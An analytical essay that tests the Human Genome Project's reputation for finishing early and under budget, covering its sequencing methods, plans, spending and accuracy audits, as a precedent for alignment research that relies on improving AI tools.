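# The Human Genome Project as a precedent for alignment research that counts on improving AI tools

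## What the genome project was and why it is cited as a precedent

The Human Genome Project (HGP) was the publicly funded international effort to map and sequence human DNA. Two US agencies, the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) and the Department of Energy, led the work. The project formally began in October 1990, and its leaders declared it complete in April 2003. NHGRI's announcement, *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), claimed that the project had finished more than two years early and cost less than Congress had expected. *The Long Road to Complete the Human Genome Project*, a retrospective in the magazine The Scientist, repeats the claim.

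That reputation makes the HGP a tempting precedent for other large and uncertain research programmes. One candidate is AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Some plans for this research count on AI systems to do much of the work, and AI systems keep improving. DNA sequencing also improved during the HGP, becoming much cheaper. If cheaper sequencing is why the project finished early, perhaps better AI will similarly speed up alignment research.

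### Reading DNA in short pieces

A genome is an organism's complete set of DNA. Each DNA molecule consists of two twisting strands, and each strand is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, the bases A, C, G and T. An A on one strand always pairs with a T on the other, and a C with a G, so the order of bases on one strand determines the order on the other. The human genome has about three billion of these pairs. According to NHGRI's Q&A page *The Human Genome Project*, the project's main task was to sequence the genome, which means determining the order of the pairs.

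No machine could read a human chromosome from end to end, and none can today. The HGP relied on a method that the biochemist Frederick Sanger and his colleagues developed in 1977. Heather and Chain (2016) explain the chemistry in *The sequence of sequencers*. A laboratory takes many copies of a DNA fragment and lets an enzyme build a matching strand along each copy, one base at a time. The mixture also contains a small share of altered bases, which the enzyme can attach but cannot build on, so a strand stops growing once it includes one. Because this happens at random, the laboratory ends up with strands of every possible length, each ending in an altered base. An electric current pulls the strands through a gel, where short ones travel faster than long ones. The altered base on the shortest strand gives the first letter of the sequence, the one on the next shortest gives the second, and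 so on.

Sanger's original version needed four separate reactions, one for each base, and radioactive labels. Fluorescent dyes later allowed all four reactions to run in one vessel, and thin capillary tubes replaced the slabs of gel, which made the process much easier to automate. But these automated machines still produced short "reads" of slightly under 1,000 bases. At 500 bases a read, covering three billion bases once would take six million reads.

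A sequencing project has to read each base several times, because machines make errors and a computer can correct them by comparing readings. Reads also have to overlap, since the overlaps show which read comes next. When the fragments are random, some stretches get many reads and others get none. Coverage is the average number of times a project has read each base. If the coverage is *c* and reads fall purely at random, the chance that a given base gets no read is about *e*^(−*c*). At onefold coverage that is 37 percent. *The sequence of the human genome* (2001), the main paper of the private company Celera, reports 27.3 million reads, averaging about 540 bases each, for 5.11-fold coverage. At that coverage the formula gives 0.6 percent, or more than 17 million unread bases. In practice more bases are missed, because some stretches of DNA are hard to copy or read at all.

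A computer program then assembles the reads by joining pairs in which the end of one matches the beginning of another, until the next join is ambiguous. Taylor, Eizenga and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Human Genome Project*, compare this to a jigsaw puzzle in which repetitive DNA is the blue sky. If the same stretch of 5,000 bases occurs in two places, a 500-base read from the middle of it fits both equally well. The program must then either leave a gap or risk joining pieces that don't belong together.

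### Two ways of dividing the work

Clone-based sequencing divides the genome into parts that can be assembled separately. Researchers cut the genome into large pieces and insert them into bacteria, which copy the pieces as they multiply. Each copied piece is called a clone. The researchers work out where on the chromosomes each clone belongs, then break it into small fragments, sequence those and assemble the clone. According to *Minimus*, a paper about assembly software, a clone is typically 50,000 to 150,000 bases long and takes roughly 2,000 to 3,000 reads to sequence. At 500 bases a read, 2,000 reads would cover even the largest of these clones more than six times. A repeat with copies far apart in the genome causes little trouble in assembly, because a single clone will probably contain only one of them. The drawback, as Taylor and colleagues point out, is the massive laboratory effort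 of making and ordering enough clones to span the genome.

Whole-genome shotgun sequencing does without the map. Researchers break up the entire genome, sequence random fragments and use one very large computation to order them. *Microbial genome sequencing* describes how this worked for a bacterium, *Haemophilus influenzae*, in 1995. Until then, the largest genome sequenced with a random strategy was a virus with 48,502 bases, because the software could not handle more. Celera applied the method to the human genome. *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies* (2004) reports that Celera got across repeats by sequencing both ends of fragments of known length, about 2,000, 10,000 and 50,000 bases. Two reads known to lie about 10,000 bases apart can bridge a 5,000-base repeat if each lands in unique DNA on either side. Celera's 2001 paper also used the HGP's public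 data, so people have argued about how much the shotgun method achieved by itself.

### From the first meeting to the finished sequence

Waterman (2021), in *The Human Genome Project*, traces the idea to a two-day meeting of a dozen experts at the University of California, Santa Cruz, where he was the only mathematician. The fullest administrative account of what followed is *Unsung Contributors to the Human Genome Project*, by Guyer, Wetterstrand and Peterson, who write as insiders at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They date the joint announcement of the drafts to 2001, the year the drafts were published, but NHGRI's documents date it to June 2000.

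| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 1985 | Experts at Santa Cruz discuss sequencing the whole human genome |
| 1988 | A committee of the US National Research Council recommends a dedicated project |
| October 1990 | The HGP formally begins, with mapping as its first phase |
| 1995 | NIH invites proposals for pilot projects in human sequencing |
| May 1998 | News breaks of the private rival that became Celera |
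| October 1998 | The HGP adds a draft sequence to its goals and moves the finished sequence up to 2003 |
| June 2000 | The HGP and Celera announce drafts |
| February 2001 | Both publish their drafts |
| April 2003 | The HGP announces its finished sequence |
| March 2022 | A later consortium publishes the first gapless human genome |

NIH and the Department of Energy paid for the American share. The other big funder was the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, which together with NHGRI, NIH's genome institute, funded most of the large-scale human sequencing. Public agencies in several other countries also contributed, and 20 centres in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and China did the sequencing. Nobody was in overall charge, and each agency followed its own rules and made its own decisions.

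Tools also changed midway through the mapping phase. A genetic map places markers, recognisable spots where people's DNA differs, along the chromosomes. The first complete human genetic map, in 1987, had 403 markers of a type that was slow to work with, and by 1991 people were asking whether the HGP would reach its target for a denser map. NIH set up an interim project to produce a map coarser than the target. Then a new, much more convenient type of marker appeared and overtook the interim project. The map released in 1994 had 5,826 markers and exceeded the target.

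Work on the physical map, which put the clones in order, went less smoothly. Some cloned pieces lost DNA as they grew, others fused material from different parts of the genome, and some regions seemed impossible to clone. Meanwhile, laboratories practised sequencing on smaller genomes, such as those of yeast and a roundworm. In 1994 John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who led the roundworm work, asked to start sequencing human DNA two or three years before NIH had expected to fund it. NIH compromised with three-year pilot projects. Even during these pilots, laboratories kept running short of mapped clones, because faster sequencing had made mapping the bottleneck.

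By the spring of 1998, the HGP was halfway through its fifteen-year plan and had finished very little of the genome. Guyer and colleagues say about 5 percent, although the 22.8 million finished bases they mention would be less than 1 percent of the genome's three billion. Celera appeared at that point and, according to *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of data sharing in the HGP, promised a complete sequence at a far lower cost, using new machines that could run around the clock. The HGP responded by aiming first for a draft sequence, which would have many gaps and a higher error rate but which biologists could already use. It then turned the draft into a finished sequence, meaning one with at most one error in 10,000 bases and few gaps.

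### The argument from the precedent

The HGP's success is usually explained by its fixed, checkable endpoint, its falling costs and the presence of a competitor. NHGRI's fact sheet *Human Genome Project* gives some of the credit to a deliberate focus on technology, while The Scientist mentions both better technology and pressure from the private sector. Guyer and colleagues instead credit cooperation between laboratories, flexible grants and unusually close management, and they think the press largely created the "competition". They were among the project's managers, so they could be expected to notice the role of management, but their account still offers an alternative to the usual explanation.

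Applying it to alignment takes a few more terms. An alignment moonshot is an ambitious alignment programme with a low or unknown chance of success and a large payoff if it succeeds. AI-assisted alignment research is alignment research in which AI systems do a substantial part of the work, from coding to proposing and testing ideas. A tool tailwind is the speed-up that a project gains because its tools become cheaper or better while it runs. The argument then goes like this:

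1. The HGP was an ambitious research programme that reached its goal early and under budget.
2. It did so because it had a checkable endpoint, falling costs and a competitor.
3. Some alignment moonshots also have a rapidly improving tool, namely AI systems that can do research.
4. So the chances of those moonshots are better than the chances of ambitious research in general.

Step 1 is a factual claim that can be tested by comparing the original plans and budgets with what the HGP delivered and spent. A project can be early by one deadline and late by another, and it can stay under budget by leaving out some of the planned work.

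Step 2, which is about causes, is harder. Quality audits can show whether outsiders were able to check the endpoint, cost figures can show whether prices fell early enough to affect the schedule, and a comparison with Celera can give some indication of what rivalry added. But these causes are difficult to separate, because Celera and the better sequencing machines arrived together, partly through the same person. Michael Hunkapiller, who helped plan Celera, was also president of the business that made its new machines, and the HGP's own laboratories came to use machines from the same range.

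The relevant evidence on step 3 is what AI companies plan and report about using AI in research, and experiments in which AI systems attempt alignment work. The comparison with sequencing fits less well here. Sequencing machines produced what the HGP had promised to deliver, so a lower cost per base meant a cheaper genome, at least until the gaps and repeats had to be dealt with. An AI system that writes code for an alignment experiment produces an input to research, so cheaper code helps only if code was what held the research back.

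Step 4 carries over only one of the three causes. That may be enough if falling costs helped the HGP on their own. But if they helped only because everyone agreed on what counted as a finished base, we can't expect a moonshot without a checkable endpoint to benefit in the same way. The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because it would hold even if a programme's chances rose only from 1 percent to 2 percent.

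A single success also can't supply a base rate, which is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. The HGP counts as one success, but it doesn't show how many similar programmes were attempted. People cite it because it succeeded, and they could have found a success to cite whether 90 percent of ambitious research programmes work out or 1 percent do, so the example gives no reason to prefer one figure over the other. Its success would be some evidence, though weak, that such programmes tend to succeed if someone had drawn it at random from a list of them without knowing how it turned out. An estimate would also have to count the failures, including projects whose tools improved quickly and which still got nowhere. The HGP can offer a well-documented case of how cheaper tools affected a schedule, and of what else had to be in place for them to do so.

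## What the plans and accounts show about time and money

The claim that the HGP finished early and under budget rests on two comparisons in NHGRI's April 2003 announcement. Congress was told at the outset that the project would cost about $3 billion in 1991 dollars and finish by the end of 2005. It cost $2.7 billion, also in 1991 dollars, and finished two and a half years early. But 2005 was only one of several finishing dates that planners had in mind, and the $2.7 billion covers spending by only one of the countries that did the work.

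### Where the $3 billion came from

In June 1986, Walter Gilbert, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on DNA sequencing, caused an uproar by estimating that sequencing the human genome would cost about $3 billion, at $1 a base. *Early Skirmishes*, a chapter of Robert Cook-Deegan's history *The Gene Wars*, describes how he presented the estimate at an extra evening session of a symposium at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Known DNA sequence was growing by about two million bases a year, and at that rate the human genome would take more than a thousand years. Gilbert thought it would take a hundred years with no special effort, and far less with a dedicated project of 30,000 person-years. Many of the younger scientists in the room feared that the money would come out of their own grants.

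The first full proposal was *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988), from the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. The Council's committee based its estimate on the output of one skilled worker, who produced 50,000 to 100,000 finished bases a year and cost a laboratory about $100,000, or $1 to $2 per base. At the faster rate, which nobody had yet sustained for long, the human genome would take 30,000 person-years and cost $3 billion. The committee also wanted the genomes of other species for comparison, which would double the cost.

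The committee's proposed budget also came to $3 billion, but it was calculated differently, as $200 million a year for 15 years. The National Research Council put the annual amount at roughly 3 percent of federal spending on biological research. In the early years, $120 million a year would pay for 1,200 people, $55 million for construction and equipment, and $25 million for shared services such as a data centre and quality control. The 1,200 people would have to make the maps, study other species and develop new methods as well as sequence human DNA. The sequencing alone would have taken them 25 to 50 years with the tools of 1987, even if all of them had worked on nothing else.

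The plan depended on better tools. The committee divided the 15 years into three five-year periods and assumed that in each new period the same money would pay for work five times as complex, a 25-fold gain by the third period. It also wanted the laboratories to reach a combined capacity of one billion bases a year by 2000, after which it thought completing the genome would be realistic. At that pace, sequencing three billion bases would take three years and finish in about 2003.

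The HGP's schedule assumed from the beginning that tools would improve a great deal. The usual explanation of the project's success, that cheaper sequencing let it finish early, therefore needs evidence that sequencing improved faster than the planners had assumed.

The 15-year timeline was also partly the result of bargaining. According to *Early Skirmishes*, a subgroup of the committee first offered three annual budgets, ranging from $50 million, which would finish the job in 2025, to $200 million, which would finish it in 2000. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, objected that members would pick the middle option to seem reasonable, and suggested adding a $500 million option. The committee settled on a budget near $200 million and a 15-year timeline, though its summary also refers more loosely to "the next two decades". The public heard the 15-year version, for example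 in the Los Angeles Times' *$3-Billion Effort to Map Every Human Gene Sought*, which reported that the government was then spending about $30 million a year.

### Three plans and a restarted clock

The first five-year plan, NIH and the U.S. Department of Energy's *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), took effect on 1 October 1990. Elke Jordan, who had set up NIH's genome office two years earlier, recalls in *Challenges in the Early Years of the Human Genome Project* that the project's advisers argued heatedly over how to balance realism and ambition in the plan's goals, and that they were guided by a budget of $200 million a year and a 15-year timeline.

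The agencies kept the 15-year schedule but restarted the count in October 1990, which moved the end date from 2003, fifteen years after the Council's report, to 2005. In the plan's budget passage, which the U.S. Department of Energy has archived, they describe fiscal years 1988 to 1990 as a time for getting organised. (A US fiscal year begins in October of the previous calendar year.) The restart was reasonable, since spending in 1988 was far below $200 million. But work was already under way in those three years, and the yearly figures in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Budget* add up to $161 million for them.

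The second plan came in 1993, two years before the first ran out. In *A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project*, Collins and Galas reported that the project was on track and extended its goals to September 1998. In October 1998, Collins, Patrinos and colleagues published the third plan, *New Goals for the U.S. Human Genome Project*, which declared all the major goals of the second plan met and moved the deadline for the finished sequence up to the end of 2003. The planners themselves called this target "audacious", according to *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003* (1998), a news article in the journal Genome Research. The project's leaders soon moved the deadline for the working draft from December 2001 to spring 2000, with private competitors close behind, as The Scientist reported in *Genome Project Moves Up Deadline for 'Working Draft'*.

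The table below compares the main targets with the results. The 1993 targets come from Human Genome News' *Revised 5-year Research Goals of the U.S. Human Genome Project* (1993), and the 1998 targets come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Third 5-Year Research Goals of the U.S. Human Genome Project*. Most of the results come from the department's *Research Goals*. Genetic map distances are in centimorgans (cM). Two markers are 1 cM apart if the shuffling of DNA between generations separates them about one time in a hundred.

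| Target | Set in | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic map with a marker about every 1 cM | 1988 | Within 5 years | 1-cM map in September 1994 |
| Genetic map with a marker every 2 to 5 cM | 1990, kept in 1993 | 1995 | The same map, about a year early |
| Ordered clones covering the genome | 1988 | Within 10 years | Laboratories still ran short of mapped clones in the late 1990s |
| Physical map with a marker every 100,000 bases, or about 30,000 in all | 1993 | September 1998 | 52,000 markers in October 1998 |
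| Capacity of one billion bases a year | 1988 | 2000 | More than 1.4 billion a year by November 2002 |
| Draft covering 90 percent of the genome | 1998 | End of 2001, later spring 2000 | June 2000, covering 90 percent of the gene-containing part |
| One-third of the sequence finished | 1998 | End of 2001 | 28 percent of the June 2000 draft was already in finished form |
| Complete human sequence | 1988, 1990 and 1998 | About 2003, then 2005, then the end of 2003 | April 2003, with 99 percent of the gene-containing part finished |

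The HGP's record is good, and it beat several targets by a wide margin. But the record looks best against the later plans, which the managers wrote when they knew more about what they could do. The 1993 revision gave the project until September 1998 to complete its physical map, three years after the first plan ended, so success in 1998 doesn't show that the original timetable would have held. The results for the draft and the finished sequence are percentages of the gene-containing part of the genome, whereas the 1998 targets referred to the whole genome.

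### The map that fell behind

The genetic map was supposed to be the easy part of the project. In 1988 the National Research Council described the method as relatively mature and expected a finer map to come mainly from using it on a larger scale. The council had in mind markers called RFLPs, which are sites where a particular enzyme cuts some people's DNA but not others'. Laboratories detect the difference by comparing the lengths of the resulting fragments. The council's committee thought this work so routine that agencies should buy it under contract instead of funding it through research grants.

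Building the linkage map was routine work, which discouraged both reviewers and scientists. In *Creation Of Linkage Map Falters, Posing Delay For Genome Project*, a news report from the early 1990s, Anderson described the map as several years behind schedule. NIH review panels had turned against some proposals because they found them "boring", and many of the scientists who were funded had moved part of their effort to more exciting problems. Researchers doubted that anyone could still finish the map within the five-year plan.

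Microsatellites, the new type of marker that overtook NIH's interim mapping project, rescued the map. They are short stretches of DNA in which the same few letters repeat, and the number of repeats varies from person to person. A laboratory can copy just that stretch in a test tube and measure its length, which is far quicker than working with the older RFLP markers. The U.S. Department of Energy counts 3,000 markers in the September 1994 map and NIH's own managers count 5,826, both well above the 600 to 1,500 that the target required.

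The arrival of microsatellites is the clearest case in the HGP's early history of a better tool saving a late task. It also counts against the planners' foresight. They expected sequencing to need new inventions and mapping to need mostly effort, but mapping stalled until an invention they had not scheduled came along. If microsatellites had arrived three years later, the same map would probably now be an example of how large projects miss their deadlines.

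### Whether the project saved money

The HGP ran for 12.5 years, from October 1990 to April 2003. If it cost $2.7 billion, it spent $216 million a year, more than the planned $200 million. At the planned rate, 12.5 years would have cost $2.5 billion, so the project overspent by $200 million while it ran. It saved $500 million by ending two and a half years early, which left a net saving of $300 million, or 10 percent of the planned budget.

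If the Council's $200 million was in 1988 dollars, annual spending was slightly below the plan. Consumer prices rose about 15 percent between 1988 and 1991, so the planned amount would be about $230 million in 1991 dollars. But the promise that NHGRI cites was $3 billion in 1991 dollars, which is $200 million a year.

The U.S. Department of Energy's yearly figures allow a rough check. The last column of the table below converts each year's spending to 1991 dollars using the US consumer price index.

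| Fiscal years | At $200 million a year | Spent, in dollars of the time | Spent, in 1991 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 to 1995 | $1.00 billion | $0.88 billion | $0.83 billion |
| 1996 to 2000 | $1.00 billion | $1.49 billion | $1.23 billion |
| 2001 to 2003 | $0.60 billion | $1.27 billion | $0.96 billion |
| Total | $2.60 billion | $3.64 billion | $3.02 billion |

By this count, the US government had spent the whole $3 billion by September 2003. Counting only half of the last fiscal year, because the project ended in April, lowers the total to about $2.9 billion. Using an index of biomedical research costs, which rose faster than consumer prices, would lower it further, and NHGRI may have arrived at $2.7 billion this way. The official figure is therefore plausible, but the choice of price index and closing date can change the total by about as much as the saving. It would be safer to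 say that the HGP cost roughly what its planners had promised.

That is still unusual for a project of this size, but the average doesn't show how unevenly the funding arrived. Congress gave the project less than $200 million in each fiscal year up to 1994, although the 1990 plan had assumed that funding would reach that level quickly. More than half of the total arrived in the last five fiscal years. The project met its early goals with less money than planned and then did most of its sequencing with considerably more.

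### What the total includes and who else paid

Human sequencing took up only a small fraction of the budget, according to the U.S. Department of Energy, so neither the $3 billion nor the $2.7 billion is the price of sequencing one human genome. The rest paid for studies of human disease and of organisms from bacteria to mice, new laboratory technology, computing, and research into the ethical, legal and social consequences of genetics. The two agencies each set aside 3 to 5 percent for the last of these, which comes to $110 million to $180 million over fiscal years 1991 to 2003.

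The HGP mostly added to its planned work instead of cutting it. It set out to map 100,000 of the single-letter differences between people's genomes and mapped 3.7 million. It also produced drafts of the mouse and rat genomes, which NHGRI counts as bonuses. The yearly figures leave out construction costs, which the department says were very small. The Council's $200 million a year included up to $55 million for construction and equipment, so the two budgets don't cover quite the same things.

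Foreign spending is a larger omission. In *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*, Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand caution from experience at NHGRI that the $2.7 billion figure depends on which activities one counts. For instance, other funders paid for part of the work on model organisms. The two add that foreign contributions are hard to estimate and that the published totals don't consistently include them. According to Jordan, every country that joined had to find its own money.

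Those contributions were substantial. The Sanger Centre in England, which the Wellcome Trust funded, was one of the five centres that produced the most sequence; the other four were American. People usually credit it alone with about a third of the finished human sequence. Most of the American money went on things other than human sequencing, so this share doesn't imply that the true cost was half as much again as $2.7 billion. One of the HGP's goals was to finish sequence for less than 25 cents a base. At that price, sequencing a third of the genome, or one billion bases, would have cost $250 million in the prices of the time. That is most of the claimed saving, and it leaves out the work done in Japan, France, Germany and China.

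So a US budget is a poor measure of what an international product cost. The Council's committee expected Europe and Japan to do some of the research, but it estimated that an effective project to map and sequence the human genome would cost $200 million a year, with no deduction for foreign help. When the HGP's supporters compare that estimate with American spending alone, they treat work paid for by British donors as a gain in efficiency.

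### Whether the schedule was padded

A project can also finish early because its managers asked for more time than they needed. The best-known sceptical forecast suggests that the Human Genome Project's managers hadn't. David Baltimore, another Nobel laureate, estimated in the mid-1980s that sequencing the genome would take 100 years. According to *Notes from a Revolution*, in Issues in Science and Technology, he would have been about right if technology had not improved, and better technology cut the time to 15 years. But the Council's estimate of 30,000 person-years comes to a century only if about 300 people do the work. With 1,200 people it comes to 25 years, so some of the time saved was due to money and staff, and only the rest to better tools.

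Most of the other critics didn't predict a date. According to Issues in Science and Technology, Martin Rechsteiner, a biochemist at the University of Utah, called the project a waste of national resources, and the cancer researcher Robert Weinberg expected to learn little from it because so little of the genome codes for proteins. The microbiologist Bernard Davis told a Senate hearing in July 1990 that individual researchers would map and sequence the genome anyway. Of these three claims, only Davis's bears on timing, and Gilbert guessed that the work would take a century without a special effort. The HGP's completion in 2003 is good evidence against Davis's claim. It doesn't settle whether the money would have done more good elsewhere, which was many opponents' concern.

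Other evidence also suggests that the schedule was demanding. The planners were counting on tools that did not exist. *Human Genome Research*, an archived US government page, explains that the technology available shortly after 1990 could have done the job but would have taken an unacceptable amount of money and time, so the project set out to make mapping and sequencing 10 to 20 times more efficient. Bruce Alberts, who chaired the Council's committee, recalled in 2003 that in 1988 its members weren't sure that even 99.9 percent accuracy was possible. And in 1998, halfway through the fifteen years, the laboratories had finished very little of the genome, which would be unusual if the schedule had been padded.

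However, the managers had reasons to choose a date they could meet. Jordan remembers the annual funding vote as a nail-biter, and a missed deadline would have made the vote even tenser. The subgroup had also first estimated that $200 million a year would complete the project in 2000, five years before the date Congress eventually heard.

The schedule was probably an honest guess, and it became somewhat easier to meet when the agencies restarted the fifteen-year count in 1990. The project counts as early only because of that restart. The Council released its report on 11 February 1988, so fifteen years from that date ended in February 2003, two months before the HGP's leaders declared the project complete.

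## How the endpoint was defined and checked

The HGP counts as complete in 2003 only because its participants had agreed on what "finished" meant. Anyone with the clones and a sequencing machine could check whether the sequence met the limit of one error in 10,000 bases. The rule about gaps was looser, because it allowed any gap that nobody could reliably close with the technology of the time.

### The finished standard

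The error limit was set after the project began. At a workshop in 1996, NHGRI and its advisers recommended it for the pilot projects in human sequencing, noting that longer-term needs might differ. Sequencing centres and funders from several countries adopted it early the next year at a meeting in Bermuda. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Bermuda-Quality Sequence*, they applied it to "most sequence" and agreed to eliminate gaps only as a long-term goal. Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* dates the definition to about 1989, but the records of the two meetings suggest that people were still working it out in 1996.

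So the "fixed endpoint" of the usual explanation wasn't set until about six years into the project, which was still early enough to govern most of the sequencing. Felsenfeld, Peterson and colleagues (1999), in *Assessing the Quality of the DNA Sequence from The Human Genome Project*, counted 84.4 million finished human bases in the public databases in February 1998, a year after the Bermuda meeting, which left about 97 percent of the genome to finish.

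Felsenfeld and his co-authors, who worked at NHGRI, also give a scientific reason for wanting high accuracy. Common single-letter differences between people occur at about one base in 1,000, so a sequence with errors that frequent would be little help in finding them. At one error in 10,000, the real differences outnumber the errors by about ten to one. This didn't settle the exact limit, and experts who briefed a study in the U.S. Department of Energy's archive held a wide range of opinions on it.

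Phred, a program by Phil Green and his colleagues, let laboratories apply the limit to individual bases. It examines the signal from the sequencing machine, estimates the probability *P* that a base is wrong, and reports this as a quality score, *Q* = −10 × log₁₀ *P*. Each additional 10 points means the chance of an error is a tenth as large. A base with a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong scores 20, and one with a 1 in 10,000 chance scores 40.

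| Score | Chance that a base is wrong | Accuracy | Errors expected in 2.85 billion bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q20 | 1 in 100 | 99% | 28.5 million |
| Q30 | 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 2.85 million |
| Q40 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% | 285,000 |
| Q50 | 1 in 100,000 | 99.999% | 28,500 |

These accuracy levels are easy to mix up. In *Unsung Contributors to the Human Genome Project*, Guyer, Wetterstrand and Peterson equate one error in 100,000 bases with 99.99 percent accuracy, when it is 99.999 percent. The standard was 99.99 percent, or one error in 10,000 bases, and the final checks found roughly one in 100,000.

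The finished sequence can reach Q40 even if no single read does. If two reads each have a 1 in 100 chance of getting a base wrong (Q20), and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 1 time in 10,000 (Q40). The scores add, which is another reason to read each base several times. But they can't be added if both reads go wrong for the same reason, for instance because the DNA folds up in a way that hides a base. NHGRI's *Standard Finishing Practices and Annotation of Problem Regions* (2001) therefore called for centres to read both strands or use a second kind of chemistry, unless the data were already of high quality (Q30).

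### Production targets and cross-checks

At first the laboratories counted their output in different ways, so NHGRI's managers couldn't compare them. The managers introduced a standard progress report and, as they recount in *Unsung Contributors to the Human Genome Project*, credited a centre only with bases that met the Q40 standard and were already in a public database. The Wellcome Trust, the other main funder, agreed to the same rule, which made it international.

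Each American centre also set itself a numerical target for every year of its grant. When NHGRI scaled up sequencing in 1999, it made these targets a condition of funding, and its staff could raise or cut a grant partway through. Staff and outside advisers visited the centres at least once a year, and the largest centres had a weekly conference call with their funders.

Centres had to put their raw data in public databases every 24 hours, and data they kept to themselves didn't count towards their targets. This made it hard to exaggerate progress. It also meant the data came out without peer review, and Felsenfeld and colleagues expected that nobody would directly repeat most of the work. They concluded that the project needed its own way of measuring quality.

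The centres began by checking one another's work. In the spring of 1997, nine groups with NHGRI grants took part in a trial. For each pilot project, two other laboratories received the raw computer files for two clones, tried to reassemble the sequences, and counted the places where their versions differed from the published ones. The two laboratories didn't always find the same errors, but they could usually tell good work from bad.

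A larger exercise began that September, and this time the checkers also resequenced DNA to settle disagreements. NHGRI picked 37 of the 420 clones then listed as finished. One was the wrong clone because somebody had mixed up the samples. Of the other 36 clones, 22 met the standard of one error in 10,000 bases, ten had between one and two errors per 10,000, and four had more than two.

Felsenfeld and colleagues concluded that most centres were meeting the standard and reported 120 errors in 1.59 million bases, or about one in 13,000. But that count leaves out the three worst clones, which contained almost half of all the errors. With those clones included, the rate is between one in 7,000 and one in 8,000, so the sample as a whole missed the standard. The managers' later account in *Unsung Contributors* gives the 120 errors as the total and doesn't mention the exclusion.

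The figures also make the centres' work look somewhat worse than it was. They are based on the worse of the two checkers' reports for each clone and leave out the centres' replies. For seven of the ten near misses, the other checker thought the clone had passed. Old clones were eligible too, and some no longer reflected how a centre worked.

On the stricter count, 14 of the 36 clones failed. The checks also helped improve the work, because more than half of the single-base errors looked like manual editing mistakes, which the checkers could correct from the original data without resequencing. But the effort was a burden on the centres doing the checking, which were already working at full capacity. Felsenfeld and colleagues suggested that a single specialised laboratory might do the job better.

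### The audit of the finished sequence

NHGRI had the Stanford Human Genome Center do the final assessment. Stanford was part of the HGP, so the auditors were independent of the seven centres they examined but not of the project. *Quality assessment of the human genome sequence*, published in 2004 by Schmutz, Wheeler and colleagues, describes a much more thorough test than reassembling old files. The Stanford researchers took stored samples of the original clones, broke the DNA into new fragments and read every base another three or four times on average. They then combined the new reads with the old ones, resolved the difficult spots and compared the result with what the centre had submitted.

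| | Three largest NHGRI-funded centres | Four smaller centres | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones analysed | 117 | 80 | 197 |
| Bases analysed | 20.3 million | 13.9 million | 34.2 million |
| Wrong bases, leaving out large errors | 255 | 381 | 636 |
| Error rate | 1 in 79,621 | 1 in 36,448 | 1 in 53,758 |
| Large errors | 5 | 8 | 13 |

All seven centres met the standard, and even the least accurate had one wrong base in 25,420. Fifty-nine clones had no errors at all. Thirteen clones fell short of the standard, 12 of them because of a large error, meaning a single mistake affecting at least 50 consecutive bases. Most of the large errors came from clones that had lost some DNA or from incorrectly joined repeats.

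Schmutz and colleagues weighted the centres by how much of the genome each had sequenced, and estimated nine wrong bases per million and one large error per six million bases. For the whole sequence, that would be about 26,000 wrong bases and 475 large errors. Their conclusion that the HGP had beaten its accuracy standard tenfold depends on this weighting, though the error rate in the unweighted sample was still about five times lower than the standard allowed.

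The auditors warned against applying their results to the whole genome. They sampled clones from only 17 months of production, between February 2001 and mid-2002, and expected older clones to have more errors. The seven centres had contributed 55 percent of the sequence. Another 39 percent came from the Sanger Institute and from the Joint Genome Institute, working with Stanford. These two groups had only exchanged files and reassembled each other's clones by computer, a method that misses some errors. The auditors did not examine the last 6 percent, which came from many smaller laboratories.

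The auditors also compared each sequence with its clone, not with the human chromosome that the clone came from, so the audit could not detect changes that bacteria had made while copying the DNA. The sequencing consortium looked for such changes by comparing overlapping clones across about 174 million bases, and found an error rate of about one in 100,000, in line with the audit. It also sequenced both ends of about 750,000 fragments, each about 40,000 bases long, and looked for places where the two ends lay too close together in the finished sequence. From these it estimated that the sequence wrongly omitted 50 to 100 pieces, averaging about 5,000 bases.

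These checks did not require anyone to judge whether the work was important or well argued, which is rare in research. People could take a piece of human DNA not used in the assembly, look for it in the finished sequence and count the mismatches. The consortium did this with 17,458 known genes and matched 99.74 percent of them over nearly their whole length.

### What "complete" left out

The sequence that passed these checks had 2.85 billion bases and 341 gaps, down from nearly 148,000 in the draft. According to *Unsung Contributors to the Human Genome Project*, the sequence covered about 99 percent of the euchromatin, the part of the genome that contains most of the genes. But the whole genome has about 3.08 billion bases, so the HGP had sequenced around 93 percent of it.

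Most of the rest, about 198 million bases, was heterochromatin, tightly packed DNA that consists mostly of short sequences repeated many times. It includes the centromeres, the narrow points where a dividing cell pulls its chromosomes apart. The HGP didn't try to sequence these regions, because neither cloning nor assembly worked well on them. About 28 million more bases were missing from the euchromatin.

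The official goal allowed for gaps. The 1998 plan had aimed for the whole genome, but NHGRI's table of goals and results gives the target as 95 percent of the gene-containing part. NHGRI's 2003 announcement defined the permissible gaps as those that "cannot be reliably resolved with current technology".

The working rules also made allowances within clones. If a centre had tried and failed to resolve a long repeat, NHGRI's 2001 rules let it estimate the length, join the sequence on either side and note that the repeat was unresolved. The clone could then count as finished. Centres still disagreed about how to represent other kinds of gap, and NHGRI expected the details to keep changing. Schmutz and colleagues found that centres had different thresholds for calling a region finished, and that the quality they aimed for had shifted with the project's production goals.

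The draft milestone set in 1998 was an even easier target, and the version announced in June 2000 lacked about a tenth of the euchromatin. The consortium later compared its final list of gene transcripts (the copies that cells make of genes) with the draft and found that 58 percent had at least one error in the draft. Turning the draft into a finished sequence took about as much time and money as producing the draft. If the HGP had stopped in 2000, five years ahead of schedule, about half the work would have been left undone.

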